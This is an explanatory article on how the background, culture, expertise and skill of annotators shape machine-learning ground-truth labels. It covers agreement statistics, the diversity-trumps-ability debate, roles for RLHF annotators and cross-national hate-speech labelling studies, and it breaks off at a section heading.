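# Annotator diversity and machine-learning ground truth: how culture, origin, expertise and skill change the labels

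## What is ground truth in machine learning, and who produces it?

In machine learning, ground truth means the labels that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. Most of these labels come from people. A developer who wants software to spot abusive comments needs thousands of comments in which somebody has already marked the abuse. The people who label the data are annotators, though many papers call them raters or labellers. Each thing they label is an item, and the group whose labels go into a dataset is its pool.

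The term "ground truth" comes from remote sensing, where since the 1960s it has meant a measurement taken at ground level to check what an aircraft or satellite recorded. The term can mislead in machine learning because some labels, such as whether a comment is rude, can't be checked against a measurement and depend only on how people interpret the comment.

### From a comment to a label

Suppose a developer wants a model that detects toxic comments, and asks five annotators to mark a comment as toxic if it would make a reasonable reader want to leave the discussion. One comment, posted under a news story about a road accident, reads: "Typical. People from the valley shouldn't be allowed to drive." Three annotators read it as a grumble about driving and choose "not toxic". The other two know that a local minority lives in the valley, and choose "toxic". The developer takes a majority vote,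 so the dataset stores only the label "not toxic". During training, an algorithm will correct the model whenever it rates this comment as toxic, just as it would if all five annotators had agreed.

Combining several labels into one is called aggregation. Developers mostly use a majority vote for categories and an average for ratings on a scale. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) treats both as forms of averaging and describes them as the field's longstanding practice. A majority vote gives the same label for a three-to-two split as for a unanimous verdict. The result also depends a good deal on chance. If 40% of all possible annotators would call the valley comment toxic, a random draw of five will still produce a "toxic" majority about 32% of the time. Some dataset makers therefore publish disaggregated labels, which keep each annotator's answer.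 Users can still compute a majority from these answers, which nobody could recover from the majority alone.

The wording of the instruction also affects the labels. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, who showed annotators the same clothes and asked either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. Annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than that it had the relevant features. They seem to have had the consequences in mind.

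### What developers do with the labels

The toxicity model in the example is a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, and it learns directly from the labels. Developers also use labels to build benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing models. Accuracy on a benchmark is how often a model's answer matches the stored label. A model that flagged the valley comment would lose a point, even though two people in five had also flagged it.

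For chatbots, annotators read two or more replies to the same request and pick the best. Their recorded choices are called preference data. Developers train a separate model, called a reward model, on this data until it tends to score the preferred reply higher. The reward model can then score any number of new replies that no annotator has read. Developers use it to train the chatbot, rewarding replies that score well.

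The pool of annotators can be very small. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used about 40 contractors in 2022 when they trained a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions. They warned that this group was "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" whom the model would affect. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, cite that warning to support a broader claim that every ground truth is a human construction. They argue that a dataset's makers choose whom to ask and which categories to offer, and that different choices would have produced a different ground truth.

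Some of their examples don't involve opinion. One widely used dataset divides mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its labels come from a field guide, and mushrooms of unknown edibility were grouped with the poisonous ones. The dataset doesn't record which ones, so nobody can say how many published results would have changed with three categories instead of two. In another example, researchers trained a model to sort images of the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and reached 74% accuracy. They then regrouped the same pixels into 5 coarser types and reached 92%. Which labels are better depends on which types of terrain the people choosing a landing site need to distinguish.

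The idea that people construct ground truth can be taken too far. A death cap is deadly however people categorize it, so a dataset that lists it as edible is wrong. It is much less clear whether a comment's offensiveness also rests on a fact independent of people's judgments. This difference between kinds of item matters a great deal for what a varied pool of annotators can contribute.

### Who the annotators are

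For two decades the standard source of labels was the crowd platform, a website where people pick up small paid tasks. The best known, Amazon Mechanical Turk, opened in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 workers signed up. Its workers lived in more than 200 countries, according to Kauffman, a former worker there, in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026). The platform closed permanently on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026), though researchers still recruit through rivals such as Prolific. Outsourcing firms also take on many annotators, often in lower-wage countries, and label data to a client's specification. The newest part of the trade is specialist work. Brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to train models for companies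 like OpenAI and Meta, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

Users of a dataset often know very little about the people who labelled it. ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs, was central to progress in image recognition in the 2010s. Between July 2008 and April 2010, about 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers in 167 countries judged whether candidate images showed a given thing. An image was included if enough workers agreed that it did. According to Högberg and colleagues, the assumption was that people from all these places would see the pictures in the same way.

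Nobody can check that assumption from the documentation. Högberg and colleagues found that the documentation for ImageNet-1k, the widely used version with 1,000 categories, contains too little about the images, categories or labellers for an outsider to judge whether the dataset suits a given purpose. The figure of 167 countries doesn't show how the labels were distributed, and two countries could have supplied nine-tenths of them. Fleisig and colleagues point out that crowdsourcing projects often set no limit on how much one person may label, so a dataset can end up reflecting its busiest annotators. The rule for admitting images probably reduced regional variation further, because annotators were less likely to agree on a photograph that people in different regions would name differently. In *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, Hanna, Amironesei and Nicole (2021) observed that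 critics had mostly examined what datasets contain and had paid much less attention to the norms and assumptions built into them.

### Measuring agreement

Dataset makers commonly report inter-annotator agreement, a measure of how consistently annotators give the same label to the same item. The simplest version is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators match. Raw agreement is misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the other, because two annotators who nearly always answer "safe" will match on most items even if they don't read them.

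Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula as

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the raw agreement and P_e is the agreement to expect by chance, if each annotator had handed out the same proportions of labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means that the two disagree more than chance would predict.

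Suppose two annotators each label the same 100 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe:

| | B says "safe" | B says "unsafe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says "safe" | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A says "unsafe" | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They match on 85 + 5 = 90 replies, so raw agreement is 0.90. Each says "safe" 90% of the time. By chance alone, they would both say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the replies and both say "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

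This fall from 0.90 to 0.44 is an example of the kappa paradox. Had both annotators used the two labels equally often, the same 90 matches would have given a kappa of 0.80. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement in a way that stays stable when one label dominates, gives 0.88 for the table above. Kappa is still useful here. Of the 15 replies that at least one annotator called "unsafe", the two agreed on only 5. Unsafe replies matter most to someone building a safety filter, and 0.44 is a better guide than 0.90 to how the annotators handled them. But a kappa is hard to interpret without the proportions of the labels, and many papers report it without taking the imbalance into account, according to a survey of 591 language datasets by Klie and colleagues, which James cites.

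Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the labels had been assigned to items at random. It works for any number of annotators, even when some have skipped items, and on a rating scale it can treat a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. For the table above, alpha is 0.45.

The intraclass correlation, used for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between annotators or random error. Researchers report it either for a single annotator or for the average of several, and the two figures can differ widely. If it is 0.4 for one annotator, it is about 0.77 for the average of five. Averaging makes the score steadier but does not increase agreement between individual annotators.

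On the most common verbal scale, a kappa of 0.44 counts as "moderate", though James notes that the cut-offs are not universally accepted. A more serious limitation is that annotators who share a blind spot can agree and still be wrong. If all five annotators of the valley comment had come from a town where nobody had heard of the valley, they might well have chosen the same label, which would have raised the agreement score.

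### Four ways in which annotators differ

Annotators can differ in origin, culture, expertise and skill. Origin is the country or region a person comes from. Culture is the values and norms a person lives by, which follow national borders only loosely. Expertise is knowledge of the subject being labelled, such as a radiologist's knowledge of scans. Skill is the ability to annotate well, which means reading the instructions properly, paying attention and giving the same item the same label if it appears twice.

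Expertise and skill come in degrees, and more is normally better. A developer can test annotators for them, then decide how much to pay for them and how much extra weight to give the better annotators. Origin and culture can't be ranked this way. An annotator from Lagos is not in general a better or worse judge of rudeness than one from Oslo, and no test will settle which of them to hire. The developer has to decide whose judgement the label should represent, which depends on who will use the model and whom its decisions will affect.

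In practice the categories overlap. Fleisig and colleagues cite Miceli and Posada's study of Venezuelan image labellers, whose apparent errors arose because some English words and their Spanish translations cover slightly different sets of objects. In a quality check, these would have looked like poor skill. Expertise can also come from experience rather than training. The two annotators who recognised the valley knew something relevant from living there that the other three did not. This makes them community experts, as distinct from domain experts, who have professional training in the subject. Kapania and colleagues found in 2023 that machine-learning practitioners rarely recruit people for community expertise.

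### Disagreement as error and as information

Researchers have interpreted disagreement between annotators in two ways. The older view treats it as error. It assumes that every item has a true label, which each annotator reports with some noise, and that the task is to filter out the noise. Dawid and Skene gave this view its classic mathematical form in 1979, using several anaesthetists' assessments of the same patients. Their method treats each patient's true category as unknown and estimates it together with each doctor's error rates, alternating between the two until the estimates settle. In 2008, Snow and colleagues applied the same view to Mechanical Turk, testing whether several cheap labels from non-experts could match an expert's.

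Disagreement between annotators can also be read as information. Aroyo and Welty argued this in 2015 in *Truth Is a Lie*, which lists seven "myths" of human annotation, among them that each item has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. They had been collecting labels for medical sentences, where annotators had to say how two terms were related, for instance whether one caused or treated the other. They argued that when annotators split on a sentence, the cause was often an ambiguous sentence or overlapping categories, and that the split was a useful measure of how unclear the item was. Later writers have extended the argument from unclear items to differences between annotators, under the name of perspectivism.

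Researchers who treat the disagreement over the valley comment as error assume that somebody labeled it wrongly, and their remedy is to collect more labels or find better annotators. Those who treat it as information see the three-to-two split as a finding and next ask who the two were. Fleisig and colleagues trace part of the dispute between these views to the word "bias". An annotator whose answers sit far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. If that annotator knows the context better than the others, the average may reflect the others' prejudice.

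Some disagreement between annotators is plainly error, since some people click at random. But error cannot explain all of it, because annotators also disagree on tasks that look purely factual, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". Plank observed in 2022 that even among researchers who treat disagreement as information, most papers still scored models against majority-vote labels. Fleisig and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a model usually gives one answer per item, and the field has few ways to grade a single answer except by comparing it with a single label.

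## Why might a varied pool of annotators give better labels?

A varied pool might give better labels for three separate reasons. People with different backgrounds may make different mistakes, which cancel out when a developer combines their labels. They may also notice different things, and so record more between them. Where a label expresses an opinion, a varied pool may come closer to the opinions of the people the model will affect. These reasons depend on different assumptions, and a pool that provides one of the benefits can be poorly suited to another.

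### Errors cancel only if annotators don't share them

Suppose annotators estimate the number of people in photographs of crowds. Each estimate is the true number plus an error. Assume that the errors average out to zero over many photographs, that everyone's errors have the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two annotators have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The mean of n estimates then has an error variance of

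σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If r is 0, the variance is σ²/n, so a hundred annotators cut it to a hundredth of a single annotator's. If r is 1, the other 99 don't reduce it at all. For values in between, the variance falls towards rσ² as the pool grows, but never below it.

The same formula gives an effective number of annotators, meaning the number of fully independent annotators whose mean would be just as precise:

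n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A hundred annotators whose errors correlate at 0.3 are equivalent to only 3.3 independent annotators (100/30.7). Ten annotators whose errors correlate at 0.1 are equivalent to 5.3 (10/1.9), so the smaller pool provides more information. Clemen and Winkler worked out this kind of equivalence in 1985 for a decision-maker who consults several experts. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) conclude that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile, because each extra one adds almost nothing.

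Variety can help by lowering r. Suppose the correlation of 0.3 comes entirely from a shared background, and people from different backgrounds make unrelated errors. Ten annotators from each of ten backgrounds would then count as 27 independent ones, instead of 3.3. But if a correlation of 0.1 remains between the groups, perhaps because everyone is working from the same badly worded instructions, the hundred annotators count as only 7.9. Rewriting the instructions might then do more good than recruiting from an eleventh background. Developers can't estimate r from the labels alone, because annotators also agree when they are all right.

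For labels that are categories, the classic result is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then the probability that a majority vote is right rises towards 1 as the (odd) number of voters grows. When each annotator is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among five is right 68% of the time, and one among 101 is right about 98% of the time.

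Annotators can violate the independence condition without meeting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that anything that influences several voters at once, such as misleading evidence, a shared language or shared concepts, will correlate their votes. Considering each set of circumstances separately can restore independence, since people who don't influence each other are independent once the common causes are fixed. But the theorem then requires voters to do better than chance in every set of circumstances, including the misleading ones, and they usually don't.

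Suppose the comment about drivers from the valley really is an insult to a minority, and 40% of possible annotators know enough to recognise it. A majority vote among five annotators from this pool will usually give the wrong label, and a vote among 101 will give the right one only about 2% of the time. Adding annotators from the same pool makes the wrong label more likely. A majority vote in a different pool will usually give the right label only if more than half of its members recognise the insult.

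When annotators share errors, a test based on their labels can also give a perfect model and a flawed one the same score. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) describe a case in which 90% of the stored labels are correct. A model that answered every item correctly would score 90% against them. A model that repeated all of the annotators' mistakes and made as many again of its own would also score 90%, although only 80% of its answers would be correct.

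### More spread doesn't guarantee a better average

Scott Page, a social scientist known for arguing that diverse groups perform better, has popularised an identity that seems to make the case in one line:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance between the individual estimates and their own mean. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that this is a version of Pythagoras's theorem, and it holds for any set of numbers. Here it is for three groups of three people, when the true value is 50:

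| Estimates | Their average | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58, 60, 62 | 60 | 102.7 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 38, 52, 66 | 52 | 134.7 | 130.7 | 4 |
| 46, 60, 74 | 60 | 230.7 | 130.7 | 100 |

The people who guessed 38, 52 and 66 are individually worse than the like-minded group who guessed 58, 60 and 62, yet their average is far better because their errors fall on both sides of the truth. More spread does not always improve the average, however. The group that guessed 46, 60 and 74 has as much spread as the first group, but its average is no better than that of the like-minded group. All its extra spread came from less accurate guesses, so the increase in individual error exactly cancelled the benefit.

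Romaniega points out that both terms on the right of the identity come from the same estimates, so changing one can also change the other. A large collective error requires only that the average squared error be much larger than the spread, which may itself be large. He therefore objects to a lecture in which Page attributed "the madness of crowds" to like-minded people who are all wrong, though he acknowledges that Page gets this right elsewhere. But Romaniega overreaches in claiming that an increase in spread never lowers the maximum error the group could make. Estimates of 46, 50 and 54 have more spread than 58, 60 and 62 but are better in every other respect. The maximum has to rise only if the new spread exceeds the old average squared error.

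A developer therefore needs new annotators who err in the opposite direction from the old ones, or who err less. Giving different answers isn't enough, because someone who clicks at random does that too.

### Does diversity trump ability?

Hong and Page (2004) made a bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They argued that a team picked at random from a diverse population of intelligent problem solvers does better than a team of the best individuals. The claim is now usually called "diversity trumps ability", and people have cited it in support of everything from university admissions to democracy.

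Hong and Page's main evidence was a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). Problem solvers look for a high point on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height between 1 and 100. Each solver has three different step lengths between 1 and 12. It tries them in turn, moves whenever one leads to a higher point, and stops when none does. The next solver carries on from there, and the group finishes when every solver is stuck. Over 1,000 random rings, nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, against 92.53 for the nine solvers with the best individual scores. The random group did better 97.6% of the time. The best solvers on any one ring tend to have the same step lengths, so they get stuck in the same places.

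Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough random group of solvers will beat an equally large group of the best individuals from a big enough population. The conditions are that no solver ever makes a solution worse, every solver sometimes gets stuck short of the best solution, somebody in the pool can always improve on any solution except the best, and one solver is better on average than all the others.

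Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected that this theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. If there are six solvers, one for each face of a die, and you recruit a copy of whichever solver comes up on each of 50 rolls, the group will almost certainly include all six. By assumption, those six can always find the best solution between them. If you instead roll the die 10,000 times and keep the best 50, you will almost certainly get 50 copies of the single best solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The random group wins because it contains every solver, including the best one. This doesn't carry over to hiring people, who can't be copied. Thompson also gave a counterexample to the theorem as printed, showing that the theorem needs the further assumption that no two solutions are equally good.

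Thompson criticized the simulation separately because it doesn't depend on the theorem. Groups chosen to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson concluded that the random groups had benefited from randomness, which often improves algorithms, rather than from diversity.

Defenders have answered both criticisms. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's mathematical objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but finds value in the discussion of randomness. Grim and colleagues tested the randomness explanation and rejected it. Hong and Page's measure compares two lists position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different although they contain the same steps. When Grim and colleagues instead built groups to include as many different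 step lengths as possible, these groups clearly beat the random ones because they covered more of the available methods.

But they also found that the result is fragile. On a random landscape, a solver's success doesn't predict how it will do on another, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. Grim and colleagues then made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar heights and success carried over from one landscape to the next. Beyond a certain smoothness the best solvers beat the random group, though only by about half a percent at one setting. Widening the range of step lengths from 12 to 24 could put the random group ahead again. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022), Reijula and Kuorikoski concluded from their own replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. Romaniega proved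 a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity, but it too depends heavily on its assumptions, which are that the able group never makes a solution worse and that one member of the diverse group sometimes does.

Thompson seems to be right about the theorem but wrong about the simulation. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem doesn't literally apply to realistic cases, but thinks one mechanism in it is worth keeping. He calls it "baton-passing", where one person takes over when another is stuck.

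Annotators usually label the same item separately, whereas Hong and Page's solvers take turns improving a shared solution. If only one annotator finds a better label, a majority vote discards it. Hong and Page's solvers also agree on which of two solutions is better, while people judging whether a comment is offensive may never agree. The result therefore gives little support for using a varied pool when a developer combines the labels by majority vote. It is more relevant when annotators build on each other's work, for instance by taking turns adding to the description of an image.

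### Annotators with different knowledge notice different things

A varied pool can improve coverage even when annotators don't share information with each other. People from different countries may mention different objects in the same photograph, and a dataset that keeps everything they mention will include more objects than any one of them named. Page, in *Making the Difference*, calls such gains "superadditivity" and distinguishes them from portfolio effects, the benefit an investor gets from spreading risk.

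The benefit of a varied pool depends on how the developer combines the labels. If 40% of possible annotators recognise the insult in the valley comment, the probability that at least one of five will do so is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The probability that a majority of the five will is only 32%. A developer who sends every comment with at least one "toxic" label for review will therefore catch most insults of this kind.

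Keeping every label also keeps every mistake. If five annotators each wrongly flag 5% of harmless comments, and their errors are independent, together they will flag about 23% of those comments. Keeping every label may be acceptable when someone can easily check the results, as with a list of possible harms that a developer wants to investigate, but it is a poor way to produce final labels.

Even when the pool is varied, the few people who label a given item may also lack the relevant background. Suppose one annotator in ten knows the valley, and the developer sends each comment to five people at random. Then 59% of the comments will go only to people who don't know it. Fleisig and colleagues point out that the fewer people label each item, the less likely someone with the relevant background is to see it. The developer could recruit more people who know the valley, or send them the comments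 they are likely to understand best.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical study of how developers use human judgements to train chatbots, draws on standpoint epistemology, the theory that a person's social position affects what they are able to know. Outsiders often can't anticipate how a decision will harm a group, so a developer needs a wide range of annotators to find such harms. The pool doesn't have to mirror the population, and a group that makes up 1% of the population may need far more than 1% of the places.

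### Where no fact settles the matter, the label estimates what people think

Fleisig and colleagues argue that labeling tasks often have no single correct answer, either because the task is too vague or because reasonable people who understand it perfectly still disagree. Differences between annotators are then not necessarily errors or omissions. In such cases a label can at best reflect what some population thinks, and a narrow pool of annotators will reflect the wrong population.

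Suppose 30% of a forum's users belong to a group in which 70% find a certain joke offensive. Among the other users, 20% do, so 35% of the whole forum finds it offensive. If only 5% of the annotators come from the smaller group, about 22.5% of the annotators will label the joke offensive. Asking 10,000 people from this pool instead of 100 would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 22.5% instead of 35%.

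A pool drawn half from each group would be more varied than the forum, but its estimate of 45% would be wrong. The developer can correct this by weighting each group's answers by its share of the users, which brings the estimate back to 35%. Weighting works only if the pool contains enough people from each group to show what that group thinks. It also requires the developer to know which groups matter and to decide whether the relevant population is the forum's users or, for example, everyone its jokes might target.

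Workers on crowd platforms are a poor sample of almost any population. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2016 Pew survey that found American workers on Mechanical Turk were younger and more often white than Americans in general.

If a label is an estimate of opinion, comparing a model's answer with the majority vote is also a poor way to grade the model. Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the model against one annotator at a time and averaging the scores. If 40% of annotators call the valley comment toxic, a model that answers "not toxic" earns 0.6 for that item, instead of the full marks it would get against the majority vote. They recommend the same method for factual tasks where errors on obvious items matter more than errors on borderline ones. For example, a hospital may face greater liability for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than one that only 60% would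 have caught. But the score measures agreement with a random member of the pool, so it represents wider opinion only as well as the pool does.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a labeling question has one factually correct answer. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a platform that forbids "dehumanizing" posts. The platform can hold that its detailed policy determines one correct answer for every post, and that disagreement among annotators marks a difficult case. Or it can treat the policy as general guidance, and regard a post as somewhat dehumanizing if 60% of annotators think so and very dehumanizing if 90% do. The platform has to choose between these approaches, because the posts themselves don't determine which one is right.

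### Three roles for annotators

Coyne argues that developers seldom make this decision explicitly. Annotators might be extending the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. They might be giving evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they might be exercising authority, as representatives of the public who are entitled to a say in how the system behaves. Each role calls for a different pool and a different treatment of the labels:

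| Role | Whom to recruit | Is agreement between annotators a fair test? | How to combine the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Yes, and so is agreement with the designers | Majority vote |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Yes | Majority vote |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | No | The share of annotators giving each answer |
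| Authority | A random, representative sample | No | A fair procedure, with majority vote as the usual default |

Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's 2022 project with about 40 contractors. The researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They tested how often applicants agreed with the researchers' own judgements, and used 75% agreement as a rough cut-off. When annotators play this role, designers can overrule any label they think is wrong. Variety has little value here, and Coyne would expect a suitable pool to resemble the designers. Variety may still help, since annotators who all misread the designers in the same way won't correct one another. Designers may also want their system to follow a community's standards instead of their own tastes, in which case they should recruit as if they were collecting evidence about that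 community.

When annotators provide evidence, variety is worth having only to the extent that it makes the labels more accurate. The arguments about cancelling errors and coverage both concern this benefit. If a developer found one person who always knew the right answer, they would have no reason to hire a second. Much the same is true of evidence about opinions. Coyne allows that a few people with an unusually good sense of a community's standards could in principle replace a sample of its members.

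Annotators who share errors also agree, which qualifies Coyne's view that agreement is a fair test for factual labels. In a 2022 project that Coyne classes under "evidence", Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and didn't filter them by agreement, hoping to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". The researchers also discussed hard cases with the workers in a chat channel. Coyne objects that this diluted the workers' judgement with the researchers' own. It also gave the workers a shared influence, of the kind that stops errors from cancelling out.

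A representative's judgement has authority because of who that person is, whether or not it is likely to be correct. Coyne compares a pool of representatives to a "mini-legislature" and says it has a claim to authority only if its members are a random or representative selection of the public. A random sample of a varied population will be varied too, so variety is part of what gives the pool its authority. If the pool leaves out a section of the public, no expert on that section's opinions can make up for it, just as a good pollster can't take the place of a missing member of parliament. Coyne adds that small minorities may deserve some influence even when they are too few to earn a seat.

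One objection is that annotators work for the developer, who writes the questions and can ignore the answers. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and then keep their distance, and that a company could do the same. This shows that the arrangement is possible, but a company that can still discard any label it dislikes hasn't adopted it. One of Coyne's own examples, the "jury learning" that Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, fits poorly with this independence. The developer chooses which groups should decide a model's answer, and in what proportions, which makes the jury less independent than one drawn by lot.

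The right role for annotators depends on the question. Coyne would leave a chatbot's tone to its designers, treat labels on medication doses as evidence about a fact, and treat labels on offensive song lyrics as evidence about a community's views. Whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election is a matter for authority in Coyne's scheme. The election has a factual answer, but the public deserves a say in whether the chatbot gives it or declines. Since a single reply can raise several of these questions, Coyne recommends separate pools and instructions for each.

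Combining the roles in one pool can defeat its purpose. If a developer hires a representative sample and then dismisses the people who disagree with the designers, the sample is no longer representative. Vague instructions do similar damage. OpenAI's contractors had to judge whether replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne thinks annotators given such an instruction can't tell whether to apply the company's standards, their community's or their own. Some of the low agreement researchers report may come from annotators answering different questions. The most serious risk is that a company presents its labels as the verdict of experts or the public while its own staff control the outcome, which makes the annotators appear responsible for any harm.

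## Do people from different countries and cultures label the same items differently?

On average, they do. Researchers have found that people from different countries judge hate speech differently and that speakers of different languages describe photographs differently. One study found that ethnic groups differed in how accurately they drew boxes around cars. But most of these differences are modest, and people from the same country often disagree too. To show that nationality matters, a study has to find that people from different countries disagree more than any two groups of people would.

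### Hate speech in five English-speaking countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compared how people from five countries label the same posts. Its dataset, CREHate, contains 1,580 posts in English. Of these, 980 came from an older, mostly North American dataset. The other 600 came from Reddit and YouTube, 150 each for Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa, and were found by searching for words that people in those countries had listed as hateful. The 1,061 annotators came from these four countries and the United States, and all had spent most of their lives in the country they represented. Five annotators from each country marked each post as hate or not hate, and the majority vote became that country's label.

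All five countries' labels match on 56.2% of the posts. On another 25.5%, one country's label differs from the other four, and on 18.3% the countries split three to two. The 56.2% figure is low partly because a single differing label prevents a match. On average, two countries agree on 78.8% of posts. Australia and Britain agree most often (83.7%), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%). Pairs further apart on an index of cultural distance tended to agree less (a correlation of −0.66), although there are only ten pairs to compare.

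To see how much of this disagreement was due to chance, Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison without regard to nationality. For each post, they drew two groups of five at random from the 25 labels and checked whether the groups' majority votes matched. Across 100,000 repetitions, these mixed groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The agreement between Singapore and South Africa is more than eight standard deviations below that average, far too low to be explained by chance. Britain agrees with both Australia and the United States more often than the mixed groups agree with each other.

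The same check shows that nationality typically adds little disagreement. An average pair of countries disagrees on 21.2% of posts, compared with about 19% for two mixed groups of five. Larger groups might show a bigger effect of nationality, because five people give only a rough idea of what a country thinks. With 50 people per group, mixed groups would agree much more often, but countries with different views would still disagree.

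Some posts depend on local knowledge, like the comment about drivers from the valley. One is a joke that the trees in Harlem provide free public transport. To recognise the insult, a reader has to know that Harlem is a historically Black district of New York and see that the joke likens its residents to apes. Most annotators in four countries labelled it as hate, but most in South Africa did not. The South African annotators seem more likely to have been unfamiliar with Harlem than tolerant of racist jokes, though Lee and colleagues didn't ask annotators for their reasons.

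Local annotators aren't always the most likely to call a post hate. One post from the Singaporean collection complains that Malays act "holier than thou". Most Australian and most British annotators called it hate, but most Singaporean annotators didn't, even though Malays are a substantial minority in Singapore. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare Singapore's ethnic groups. Most Singaporeans are of Chinese descent, so a pool recruited by nationality alone will consist largely of people the post doesn't target.

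Two of the researchers also examined 400 posts on which countries disagreed and assigned each a probable cause. They attributed 44.3% of the cases to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity, which covers strong opinions on a divisive topic and different attitudes to swearing. Sarcasm was the most common single cause. These causes are the researchers' own interpretations, and their agreement before discussion was only 0.56 (kappa).

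### Offensive comments in 21 countries

The widest comparison is *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), in which 4,309 annotators from 21 countries in eight regions rated English comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each annotator rated 40 comments, including five obviously harmless ones as an attention check. The researchers chose many of the 4,554 comments in the full set to provoke disagreement. Half had mostly received middling toxicity scores in earlier datasets, and another 40% mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion. The results therefore probably overstate how much regions would disagree about ordinary comments.

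*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) found significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions in its main analysis of these ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China and some of its neighbours). The differences persisted after the researchers accounted for age, gender and social status.

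With so many ratings, even small differences are statistically significant. The largest gap between regions was 0.39 points, while the standard deviation of the ratings was about 1.2 points in Oceania and 1.5 in the Arab countries. Giving half of the annotators a definition of "extremely offensive language" slightly reduced the differences between regions in that group, but they were still significant.

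North America and Western Europe were one of the three pairs of regions whose averages didn't differ significantly, but their annotators still disagreed about particular comments. One comment asked whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law, and another complained about transgender athletes. Most North American annotators found both comments offensive, most Western Europeans found neither offensive, and the eight regions split four against four on each. These comments are among the most divisive in the dataset, and only about four people per region rated each one, so one or two different annotators could have reversed a region's majority view.

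Davani and colleagues also compared how much annotators agreed with people from their own region and with people from elsewhere. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.14 among annotators from sub-Saharan Africa and 0.10 between them and everyone else. In the Sinosphere, both figures were 0.09. Sharing a region raised agreement in some places, but agreement was very low everywhere, partly because the comments were so contentious.

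Annotators could also answer that they didn't understand a comment. They did so about 6% of the time in North America, Western Europe and Oceania, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. This is surprising, since the comments were in English and often concerned American politics. Perhaps people who know the context are quicker to notice when they're missing something, or perhaps annotators elsewhere prefer guessing to admitting confusion. An annotator who misses a reference may still rate the comment, and the data wouldn't distinguish that rating from an informed one.

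### Chatbot replies in India and the United States

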